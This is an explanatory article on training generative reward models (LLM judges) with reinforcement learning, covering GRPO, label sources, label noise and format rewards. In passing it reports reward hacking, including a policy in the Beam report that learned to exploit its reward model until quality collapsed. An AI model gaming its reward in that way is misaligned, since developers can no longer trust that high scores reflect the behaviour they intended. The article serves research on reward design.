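# Reward design for training generative reward models

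## What is a generative reward model, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A reward model estimates how good another model's answer is. Developers need one because much of what they want from a chatbot has no correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but it can't look up which of two cover letters reads better. So developers collect preferences, mostly from people, and train a reward model to predict them. They then use its scores in place of human judgments to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model that learns from the scores is called the policy.

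The older kind of reward model is scalar: it reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers often train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics that turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

If answer $a$ scores two points higher than answer $b$, the formula gives $a$ an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives the answers that people chose the higher probability.

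A generative reward model, or judge for short, is a language model that evaluates answers by writing out its reasons and then giving a verdict or a score. Its complete output is called a judgement, and the reasons in it are called the rationale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RM-R1* that scalar reward models are opaque because they output only a number, and that hard comparisons need reasoning. Given a mathematics question, their judge first solves it and then compares the two answers with its own solution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a scalar model returns the same number every time it is run, whereas a judge sampled several times writes different rationales, and its results can be combined by voting.

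The writing also makes a judge harder to train. A scalar score is a smooth function of the model's weights, so calculus gives the change in weights that would widen the gap between two scores. A judge's verdict comes after hundreds of sampled words, and the same calculation can't trace a wrong verdict back through the sampling to the words that produced it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a number for each finished judgement.

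### Pairwise and pointwise judging

Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80. Answer A is "12, since 10% is 8 and 5% is 4." Answer B opens with a friendly paragraph about percentages, then gives 15 as the answer.

A pairwise judge receives both answers in one prompt. It might write that 0.15 × 80 is 12, so A is correct and B is not, and end with the verdict "A". A pointwise judge receives one answer at a time. It might give A a 9 out of 10 and, in a separate run, B a 2.

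Liu and colleagues note that pairwise judges have trouble rating a single answer and need extra procedures to handle more than two, while pointwise judges can rate any number. A pairwise verdict can also change when the order of the two answers is swapped. Pointwise judges avoid this problem because they see each answer separately. But people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one consistently, so most available labels are comparisons. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to train a pointwise judge. They had it score the two answers in each pair separately and rewarded it when the better answer received the higher score.

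Some judges take intermediate forms. *Think-RM* (2025) describes a pairwise judge that gives a verdict from −3 to 3, excluding zero, to indicate how much better one answer is than the other. The judge in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two answers together, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6.

### The judge's reward and the policy's reward

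"Reward" refers to two different numbers in this work. While developers train the judge, they reward each of its judgements by comparing it with a label, the recorded correct result for that example. Once the judge is trained, its score becomes the reward for a policy, and no label is used. Reward design for judges concerns the first number, but the policy may later pick up any flaws in that design.

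In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA's researchers first trained a judge, sampling eight judgements per prompt and giving higher rewards the closer its scores and ranking came to the labels. They then trained the policy, sampling sixteen answers per prompt and using the judge's scores, with some adjustments for length, as the reward. These two stages are easy to confuse because the same algorithm often trains both the judge and the policy. For example, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same learning rate and eight samples per prompt for both. The stages are clearly separate in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), where the developers trained the judge on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before they began training the policy.

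Developers also have to convert a judge's verdict before they can use it to train a policy, because the usual algorithm requires one number for each answer (*RRC*, 2026). A scalar model outputs that number directly. With a generative model, developers commonly use the probability it assigns to the answer beating a reference answer.

### One training step

A training example for a pairwise judge consists of a question $x$, two answers $a$ and $b$, and a label $l$ marking the better answer. For the percentage question, the label is A.

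The judge receives the question, both answers, and instructions to reason first and then give a verdict in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues ask for the letter A or B in double square brackets, inside a pair of answer tags. The judge then writes several judgements of the same pair, eight in this example, which differ because each word is chosen partly by chance. Suppose that in five of them the judge works out the sum and chooses A, while in the other three it chooses B because of the friendly paragraph.

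A short program finds the verdict in each judgement and compares it with the label. In the simplest scheme, which Whitehouse and colleagues use as their main reward, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the verdict.

The next step turns these rewards into instructions for changing the model. Most of the work on judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward an output should expect. GRPO drops the critic and uses the average of the group instead. Each judgement receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward $r_i$ lies from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

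$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

With five rewards of 1 and three of 0, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$. Each right judgement therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The update makes the words of the five right judgements somewhat more likely and the words of the three wrong ones less likely, and it weights each wrong judgement more heavily because there are fewer of them.

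How strongly training reinforces or discourages a judgement depends on how often the judge is already right on that pair. If one judgement in eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the seven others. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from the pair. Pairs that are far too easy or far too hard therefore use computing time without providing a training signal.

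Leaving aside small differences between implementations, GRPO maximizes an average, taken first over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of each judgement and then over the judgements in the group, of the quantity

$$v_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in judgement $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

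The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the judge drifts from a reference model, normally the judge before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without such a restraint, a model trained on a narrow reward can lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as writing in the required layout.

The penalty and the division by the standard deviation are both optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports runs that subtract the group mean but use neither, though those runs train a policy rather than a judge. Subtracting only the mean in the worked example would give advantages of +0.375 and −0.625.

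*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the update gives every token of a judgement the same advantage. This matters for judges because a judgement that picks A after a correct calculation and one that picks A because it is shorter both receive +0.77 on every token.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The first language-model judges were general models with no special training, which developers prompted to compare two answers and explain the judgement. Researchers then began training models to judge, at first mainly by imitation, fine-tuning them to reproduce example judgements. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang et al., 2024) treated judging as ordinary next-word prediction, which let the model reason before it answered and made it possible to take a majority vote over several rationales.

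Training a model by imitation requires example rationales, and human-written ones are scarce. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan and colleagues (2024) told a model which of two answers was labelled better and asked it to explain why. This avoids the need for people to write rationales, but a model that already knows the result can justify it without working out which answer is better. When Liu and colleagues revealed the right answer to their own judge while collecting examples, they found that it sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

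Other work from this period, including Mahan and colleagues', used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes two finished outputs and adjusts the model to make the better one relatively more likely. For a judge, the two outputs can be a judgement with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. The weakness is that the pairs come from a fixed collection, so the judge learns from outputs from an earlier version of itself or from another model.

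Reinforcement learning on verdicts spread in 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 showed how far a model could get in mathematics when trained with simple rules that checked its final answers. A judge's verdict can be checked in the same way against a preference label, even when the question itself has no single right answer. Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Whitehouse and colleagues all published judges trained this way within a few months, and by January 2026 Wang and colleagues were calling it the mainstream approach.

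Imitation is still useful as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 85.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of judges. They raised its score to 89.8% with reinforcement learning and a prompt that sorts questions into reasoning and chat. When they first trained the model to imitate just under 9,000 rationales from stronger models, it reached 92.9%. Their explanation is that weaker models rarely find good criteria for judging chat through their own exploration.

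### How researchers test judges

Most tests of judges consist of preference pairs with known labels, and the score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the labelled answer. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench has about 4,000 comparisons, which test whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style.
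- JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in the version that Whitehouse and colleagues use, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two halves: some 10,000 human preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, and nearly 13,000 pairs in which one can check which answer is correct.

Random guessing scores 50% on a test of this kind. Whitehouse and colleagues score JudgeBench more strictly, counting a pair only if the judge is right in both orders of the answers, so independent coin flips would score 25%. Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

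Reinforcement learning has outperformed DPO at training judges, but not on every test. Whitehouse and colleagues used it to train judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO. With models of 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 59.8% on PPE and from 30.2% to 42.0% on JudgeBench. At 70 billion parameters, the gain on PPE shrank to 1.7 points. The DPO judge stayed slightly ahead on RewardBench, 93.8% to 93.3%, even though Whitehouse and colleagues had used that benchmark to select their models. The recipes differed in more than the algorithm, since the newer one also rewarded consistent verdicts across the two orders of the responses.

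Generative judges do not beat scalar models on every benchmark. DeepSeek's researchers built a 27-billion-parameter model of each kind. The judge scored higher on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%), but the scalar model scored higher on PPE (67.5% to 62.2%). Voting over 32 judgements with the help of an additional model raised the judge's PPE score only to 65.2%. A more recent comparison, *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), gives an 8-billion-parameter scalar model an average of 76.5% over several tests, against 65.2% for DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter judge. Scalar models are also still used in practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy on the raw score of an open scalar model, though it left out prompts with complex constraints because the model could not assess them reliably.

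### Judges in real training runs

*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies for the view that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA again trained a generative reward model from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. This time the reward model follows written principles, so that NVIDIA could steer the policy on matters such as safety and how it describes its own identity. Nano's training used its reward model in a single stage, while Super's used it throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, alongside math and coding tasks with checkable answers, and again in a final stage of RLHF.

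The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, also describes using a generative reward model, calibrated against human ratings, as the main reward for helpfulness in training a policy with 501 billion parameters. In the first version of this method, the policy's quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

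## Where do the labels come from, and what happens when they are wrong?

Training rewards a judge for agreeing with a label, so a wrong label rewards the wrong verdict. The harm depends on who or what produced the labels, and most of all on whether their errors follow a pattern.

### Two kinds of contrast

Researchers use "contrast" for two different things in this work. In a preference pair, the contrast is between a better answer and a worse one, like the correct "12" and the friendly "15" in the percentage example. The second kind, which DPO needs, is a contrast between two judgements of the same question and the same pair of answers, where one judgement reaches the right verdict and the other reaches the wrong one.

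Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, built such pairs for a judge called Con-J. They sampled eight judgements of each preference pair, sorted them by verdict, and matched right ones with wrong ones. They then minimized the DPO loss, together with a very small imitation term:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(j^+\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^+\mid p)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(j^-\mid p)}{\pi_0(j^-\mid p)}\right)$$

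Here $p$ is the prompt, $j^+$ and $j^-$ are the right and wrong judgements, $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $\eta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as the right judgement gains probability relative to the wrong one.

Wrong judgements are useful in training because right ones are worded so similarly. "The first answer contains a mistake, so I prefer the second" is right for some pairs, and the same sentence with the answers swapped is right for others. A model that only imitates right judgements can learn the phrasing without learning when each version applies. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a version of Con-J on right judgements alone. Its accuracy rose from 53.6% to 54.6% on creative writing and from 63.4% to 64.2% on mathematics. When training also contrasted right judgements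 with wrong ones, accuracy reached 72.4% on creative writing and 85.0% on mathematics.

Sometimes all eight judgements agree, which leaves nothing to contrast. Ye and colleagues therefore also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgement to fit each hint. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model, called a critic (unrelated to the critic in proximal policy optimization), to write reasoning that leads to a given verdict on a preference pair. If the judge gets a pair right, the critic writes a wrong judgement of it, and vice versa. The judge then trains on these contrasts with DPO plus imitation.

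GRPO does not need these constructions, because a group of sampled judgements often contains both right and wrong verdicts. It still requires the preference pairs and their labels.

### Sources of labels

The most direct source of labels is people. Ye and colleagues collected about 220,000 preferences in creative writing, mathematics and code. One annotator judged each pair, and a second checked the result. Huang and colleagues trained on two public collections of human preferences, and the choice of collection affected the judge's accuracy. With the same method and 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their judge scored 84.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 81.1% after training on HH-RLHF. A Qwen model of similar size showed almost the same gap.

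For some tasks, developers want experts to provide the labels. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Experts can also score answers one at a time, as they did with mathematical proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2 before DeepSeek switched to automatic labelling. Expert labels are expensive, so most collections of them are small.

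Developers can avoid annotators by deliberately making one answer worse. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges on 22,000 such pairs from an earlier project. For 17,000 of them, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model altered the user's instruction and then answered the altered version. For example, if the user asked for a packing list for a week of skiing, the altered instruction might ask for one for a week of hiking. The second list may be good, but it counts as the worse answer because it answers a different question. The other 5,000 pairs used problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with known solutions, and the worse answer was a model's solution that ended in the wrong result. Whitehouse and colleagues could therefore reward verdicts on open-ended requests in the same way as verdicts on mathematics.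 However, the WildChat labels depend on the assumption that an answer to the altered instruction is worse, whereas the mathematics labels come from a check against the known result.

A stronger model can also supply the labels. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues took a set of hard-to-check mathematics and science questions and sampled 16 answers to each from the policy they planned to train, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer correct or incorrect. The judge, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 18,774 of these answers and received a reward of 1 whenever its mark matched the larger model's. The training set was balanced between correct and incorrect answers. If three quarters had been incorrect, a judge could have averaged a reward of 0.75 by marking every answer incorrect.

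A judge trained this way is also rewarded for copying the teacher's mistakes, but it can still be more useful than the teacher. In *RLLM*, training the policy with the 32-billion-parameter judge worked better than training it with a prompted GPT-OSS-120B. One advantage of the trained judge was that its training used answers from the same policy it later scored.

Li and colleagues labelled extra story pairs with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept a pair only if every model chose the same story in both orders. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) let the judge label its own training data. They first trained it by imitation on a million labelled pairs. In each of three further rounds, it labelled half a million new pairs and then trained on the result. To limit errors, they took a majority vote over several runs and threw out labels to which the judge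 gave a low probability. These filters can't remove mistakes that the judge makes consistently and with high probability.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

Pairs that a judge always gets right produce no advantage in GRPO, so developers often remove them. Liu and colleagues did this while collecting examples for the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning, dropping an example as too easy if every sampled judgement of it was right. Huang and colleagues had a judge try 10,000 pairs three times each and kept the 1,496 on which it failed at least once. Merging near-duplicates left 870 pairs, and a filter for accuracy left 707.

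Selecting for difficulty also tends to select mislabelled pairs, because a good judge disagrees with a wrong label, which makes the pair look hard. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 labels had been wrong and that the judge had contradicted each of them at least once. Wrong labels would have made up 3% of the original collection but 20% of the 1,496 pairs that survived. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from a collection whose labels had already been carefully checked. A developer who starts from ordinary crowd-sourced preferences and keeps only the hard pairs may end up training on a set with a much higher share of wrong labels than the original.

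A second filter drops verdicts that change when the two answers swap places. Li and colleagues also used this test to sort the screenwriters' pairs, having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair in both orders. Gemini agreed with the screenwriters both times on about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third of the total. Flipping a coin for each verdict would have passed a quarter. Li and colleagues trained their judge to imitate Gemini's reasoning on the pairs that passed, and used the rest for reinforcement learning, which needs only the human label. The pass rate could mean either that Gemini was poor at judging stories or that the screenwriters' preferences varied too much to predict. The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68% of test pairs.

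These filters pull in opposite directions. Removing pairs that the judge always gets right leaves hard pairs, while requiring several models to agree leaves mostly easy ones. (Whitehouse and colleagues filtered out neither kind by order in J1; they trained on both orders of every pair and dealt with inconsistency through the reward.)

### Showing the judge the right answer

Some pairs are so hard that none of the sampled judgements is right. Liu and colleagues tried to get correct judgements for these pairs with what they call hinted sampling. They stated in the prompt which answer was best, took one judgement, and kept it if its scores agreed with the label. As described earlier, this sometimes led the judge to take shortcuts in its critiques.

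Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the hinted examples to measure what they contributed. The scores below are averages over four benchmark results, before any reinforcement learning.

| Judgements used in fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hinted and unhinted | 68.8 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 |
| Neither | 66.1 |

Hinted judgements helped despite the shortcuts, but judgements the model had worked out for itself helped more. Reinforcement learning then narrowed the gap between the judge trained on both kinds and the judge trained on neither from 2.7 points to 1.2, with final scores of 69.9 and 68.7.

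Con-J gained far more from hints, which raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 72.4% on creative writing and from 77.4% to 85.0% on mathematics. This was partly because hints supplied a contrast for pairs that otherwise had none. The training method probably mattered too. Ye and colleagues matched each hinted correct judgement with a hinted incorrect one, so any habit that comes from knowing the verdict in advance should appear in both, and DPO should do little to reinforce it. Liu and colleagues trained their model to imitate hinted judgements directly, including their shortcuts.

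### Random errors

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of the question or the answers, and the reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. A right verdict matches whenever the label is correct, so its average reward is $1-e$. A wrong verdict matches only when the label is wrong, so its average reward is $e$. The gap between them is

$$(1-e)-e=1-2e$$

With perfect labels, right verdicts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a gap of 1. If 25% of the labels are wrong, right verdicts earn 0.75 on average and wrong ones 0.25, which halves the gap to 0.5. At 50%, the gap disappears and the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation error rates between 5% and 20%, which would leave a gap of between 0.9 and 0.6.

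GRPO's rescaling of the rewards does not undo this loss, because every judgement in a group is scored against the same label. In the worked example from the previous section, five right judgements had an advantage of +0.77 and three wrong ones had −1.29. A wrong label would have swapped the rewards, giving the right judgements −0.77 and the wrong ones +1.29. Averaged over many such pairs, each advantage is $1-2e$ times what it would be with correct labels. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the average is about +0.39 for a right judgement and −0.65 for a wrong one.

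Training still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. At an error rate of $e$, averaging out the errors takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, which is four times as many at 25%. Sampling more judgements of the same pair doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same label. The KL penalty also gains weight relative to the reward, because the errors shrink the average reward gap but not the penalty.

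*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes robust DPO, which subtracts the estimated contribution of the flipped labels from the loss and divides the result by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate. This removes the bias if $e$ is known. The equivalent correction to a judge's reward would replace $r$ with $(r-e)/(1-2e)$. This would have no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the shift and the scale.

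Experiments on other kinds of reward models suggest that random label errors do limited damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a RewardBench score of 0.843 for a model trained on clean labels and 0.757 when half the labels were arbitrary. An arbitrary label is right half the time, so the error rate in the second case was about 25%, the rate at which the gap in the derivation halves. With entirely random labels, the score was 0.532, close to chance. Scores on safety questions fell least, presumably because the better answer is more obvious there. None of these models was a judge trained by reinforcement learning, but the result fits the derivation, which predicts a weaker signal that still favors the better answer.

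Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 6.09% of labels are wrong in UltraFeedback, a popular collection labelled by a language model, and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and models labelled together. If the errors in UltraFeedback were random, the gap would still be 0.88. But the paper also notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. An average of 6% could mean that the labels are coin flips on the hardest tenth of the pairs and wrong on only about 1% of the rest. A judge would then learn almost normally from most of the collection but nothing from the hardest pairs, where it most needs training.

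### Systematic errors

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because the judge can learn the pattern. For example, suppose the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and the labellers choose it in all 80. In the other 20 the shorter answer is better, but the labellers like length and choose the longer one in 14. Only 14% of the labels are wrong, and if the errors were random the gap would be large, at 0.72.

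A perfect judge agrees with 86 of these labels, while a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with 94. Reinforcement learning will therefore push the judge towards length, because that earns more reward. Within the 20 pairs where the shorter answer is better, the error rate is 70% and $1-2e$ is −0.4, so right verdicts receive less reward on average than wrong ones. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the judge learn this bias more reliably. Testing won't reveal the problem if the same people labelled the test pairs, because a judge that favours length will score higher on those too. J1's prompt includes an instruction not to let length affect the evaluation, but that instruction competes with the reward that training maximizes.

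*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a label that favours a padded answer. The task was to classify a text by replying with only a number from 1 to 14. The answer labelled as better began with the correct number but continued with a long series of invented problems and solutions, many of them wrong. RE-PO's method, which estimates how trustworthy each label is, gave this one a confidence of about 0.04. One case doesn't establish a bias, but a judge rewarded for agreeing with many such labels would learn to excuse padding.

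Labels can also mislead when they are all correct. Ye and colleagues showed this with pairs of mathematics answers in which the better answer had the right solution and the worse one didn't. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they had GPT-4o lengthen the better answer by restating it at the end. In a separate experiment, they made the better answers more conversational and the worse ones more formal. They then tested the judges on pairs with the opposite pattern, where the wrong solution was the padded or conversational one.

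Con-J withstood this better than a scalar model trained on the same data. A version of Con-J that gave verdicts without rationales did significantly worse on the reversed pairs once the change in tone affected more than about 20% of the training data, or padding more than about 33%. The two versions did equally well on ordinary test pairs, so a normal benchmark would not have revealed the difference. Con-J was trained with DPO, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be under GRPO.

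Developers can try to clean the labels before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes methods that remove or flip a label when GPT-4o gives the rejected answer a higher score, or when a committee of six reward models votes against the label. This works well only if the cleaner's errors differ from the labellers'. A cleaner that also favoured longer answers would keep the 14 wrong labels in the example and might flip the 6 correct ones.

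### Do constructed pairs teach the wrong lesson?

Ye and colleagues' experiment suggests an objection to J1's recipe. In J1's WildChat pairs, the worse answer always responds to an altered instruction, so a judge could earn nearly full reward by checking which answer fits the prompt, without learning to compare two answers that both fit it. Human preferences often depend on that comparison.

Whitehouse and colleagues report scores for the Llama models before and after training, which allows a partial test. The one unfamiliar benchmark, FollowBenchEval, has 205 pairs and measures whether a judge detects when an answer breaks explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

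| Test | 8B, before → after | 70B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 54.7 → 59.2 | 65.7 → 72.9 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 → 73.4 | 69.5 → 82.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 → 48.3 | 52.2 → 69.3 |

The strong form of the objection, that the judges learn only to spot answers to the wrong question, is wrong. The smaller judge gained 3.9 points on human preferences, although this training used no human labels. Both judges also improved greatly on RM-Bench, where the answers differ only slightly in content and style is a distraction. A judge with only that one skill would have gained little there.

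A weaker form of the argument still holds. The larger judge gained 7.2 points on checkable answers and 17.1 on explicit constraints, which are close to what the constructed pairs exercise, but only 0.4 on human preferences. Some of the gain on explicit constraints may come from greater consistency, because FollowBenchEval counts a pair only if the verdict is right in both orders. The human preference test has about 10,200 comparisons, so sampling error alone is around half a point, and the 0.4 could be no gain at all.

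The test may explain part of that result. People who vote on Chatbot Arena disagree with one another, which limits how high any judge can score, and even DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 68.0%. But DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on 237,000 preference pairs, scored 68.3%, so the larger J1 judge had some room to improve.

EvalPlanner, the earlier judge trained with DPO on the same 22,000 pairs, scored slightly lower on human preferences than the models it started from, with 55.5% against 56.4% at 8 billion parameters and 65.6% against 65.9% at 70 billion. The smaller J1 judge's gain must therefore have come partly from how Whitehouse and colleagues trained on the constructed pairs.

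## What does a format check do, and is it needed?

A judge writes ordinary text, and a program has to find the verdict in it. Suppose the judge of the percentage question finishes with "A is correct, although B is friendlier." A person can see that A won, but a program looking for a letter in double square brackets finds nothing. A judgement can also hit its length limit before it reaches a verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, allow at most 4,096 tokens.

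During the judge's training, an unreadable verdict can't match the label, so developers can count it as wrong. Unreadable verdicts cause more trouble later, when the judge scores a policy's answers. If 2% of judgements are unreadable and the policy writes sixteen answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one answer gets no score is $1-0.98^{16}$, or about 28%. The developers then have to run the judge again or fill in a default score.

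To prevent this, developers describe a layout in the judge's prompt. Some also add a format reward, which is a bonus for following that layout or a penalty for breaking it.

### What the checks look for

The usual check looks for tags, the short markers that open and close a part of the text. Much of the work on judges borrowed this check from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose model had to write its reasoning between two tags and put the answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a program could find it. Whitehouse and colleagues similarly prompt their judge to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its verdict in another.

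If the judge gives scores, the format check can test whether they fall within the allowed range. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a judge that reads two pieces of creative writing and scores each. Its format reward is +1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. An out-of-range score can still identify the better text, but it would distort an average over several judgements, since one score of 100 would outweigh a dozen 7s and 8s.

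Other checks prescribe how the judge reasons. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge at NVIDIA that works in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as logical reasoning or safety, and notes the problems it finds in each answer. In the second, it re-examines the answers using those notes and writes 1 or 2 in a box, between fixed phrases that mark the start and end of the ranking score. A judgement that leaves out the notes breaks the required format even if the verdict is readable.

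### Three ways to protect the layout

Let $c$ be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f$ be 1 if the judgement follows the layout and 0 if it doesn't. A bonus adds the two:

$$r = c+\lambda f$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. A gate multiplies them:

$$r = f\times c$$

A format check can add a bonus, which rewards a correctly formatted judgement even if its verdict is wrong, or act as a gate, which withholds all reward unless both the format and the verdict are correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a gate to train its judge of mathematical proofs.

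*DeepSeek-R1* adds its accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. Jia and colleagues' two rewards both run from −1 to +1, so if they were added the same way, a wrong verdict with both scores in range would earn −1 + 1 = 0, and a right verdict with a score of 11 would earn 1 − 1 = 0. Training would then favor neither response over the other.

Liu and colleagues chose a third design for DeepSeek's judge. They use no format reward and rely on a larger KL penalty to keep the layout intact. This works because the reference model has already learned the layout, so abandoning it raises the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes the expected tag with probability 0.99, while the judge's probability of writing it has dropped to 0.5. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence at that point is

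$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61$$

Liu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.08 turns this into a penalty of about 0.13. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Whitehouse and colleagues chose for their smaller judge, the penalty would be 0.016. The drawback is that the KL penalty applies to every token, so it penalizes the judge for finding a better argument in the same way as for dropping a tag.

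Liu and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found that 0.08 was the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, including the chat questions in RewardBench, and became biased towards other subjects. This is good evidence that their judge needed a strong restraint, but it doesn't isolate the restraint's effect on format. Their warm-up probably helped with format too, since one of its aims was to teach the judge the correct format. The warm-up used about 1.25 million examples, mostly general instructions rather than judgements.

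### What GRPO does to a format reward

The size of a bonus matters less than one might expect, because GRPO compares judgements only within a group and then rescales the differences. Once a judge always follows the layout, the bonus has no effect. In the worked example with five right verdicts and three wrong ones, if all eight judgements follow the layout, a bonus of 0.1 raises every reward and the mean by 0.1. The standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29.

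Now suppose all eight verdicts are wrong and four of the judgements follow the layout. With a bonus of 0.1, four rewards are 0.1 and four are 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the judgements that follow the layout get an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05)/0.05 = +1 and the others get −1. With a bonus of 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are the same. A smaller bonus has the same effect here because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. A judgement with a wrong verdict that follows the layout gets a larger advantage in this group than a right verdict got in the first one.

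If the developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, the small bonus gives advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, while the large one gives +0.5 and −0.5.

Size also matters in groups that contain both right and wrong verdicts. Take a group where two judgements are right and complete, two are right but lack a reasoning tag, and four are wrong but complete. Assume the program can read all eight verdicts.

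| Reward | Right, complete | Right, tag missing | Wrong, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | +1.10 | +0.89 | −1.00 |
| Bonus of 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Gate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With the small bonus, complete judgements earn slightly more, and every right verdict still earns more than every wrong one. With the large bonus or the gate, a missing tag lowers the reward as much as a wrong verdict does, so training discourages two judgements that picked the better answer.

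If all eight verdicts are wrong, however, the gate gives every judgement zero reward, whatever its layout, and the judge learns nothing from the group. This avoids rewarding wrong verdicts for neatness, but it makes training with a gate hard to start. Suppose an untrained judge follows the layout 2% of the time and gets 60% of its verdicts right. If the two are independent, only 1.2% of its judgements earn a reward. A group of eight then has about a 9% chance of containing a rewarded judgement, so roughly ten groups in eleven give no signal. At 90% compliance, almost every group gives one.

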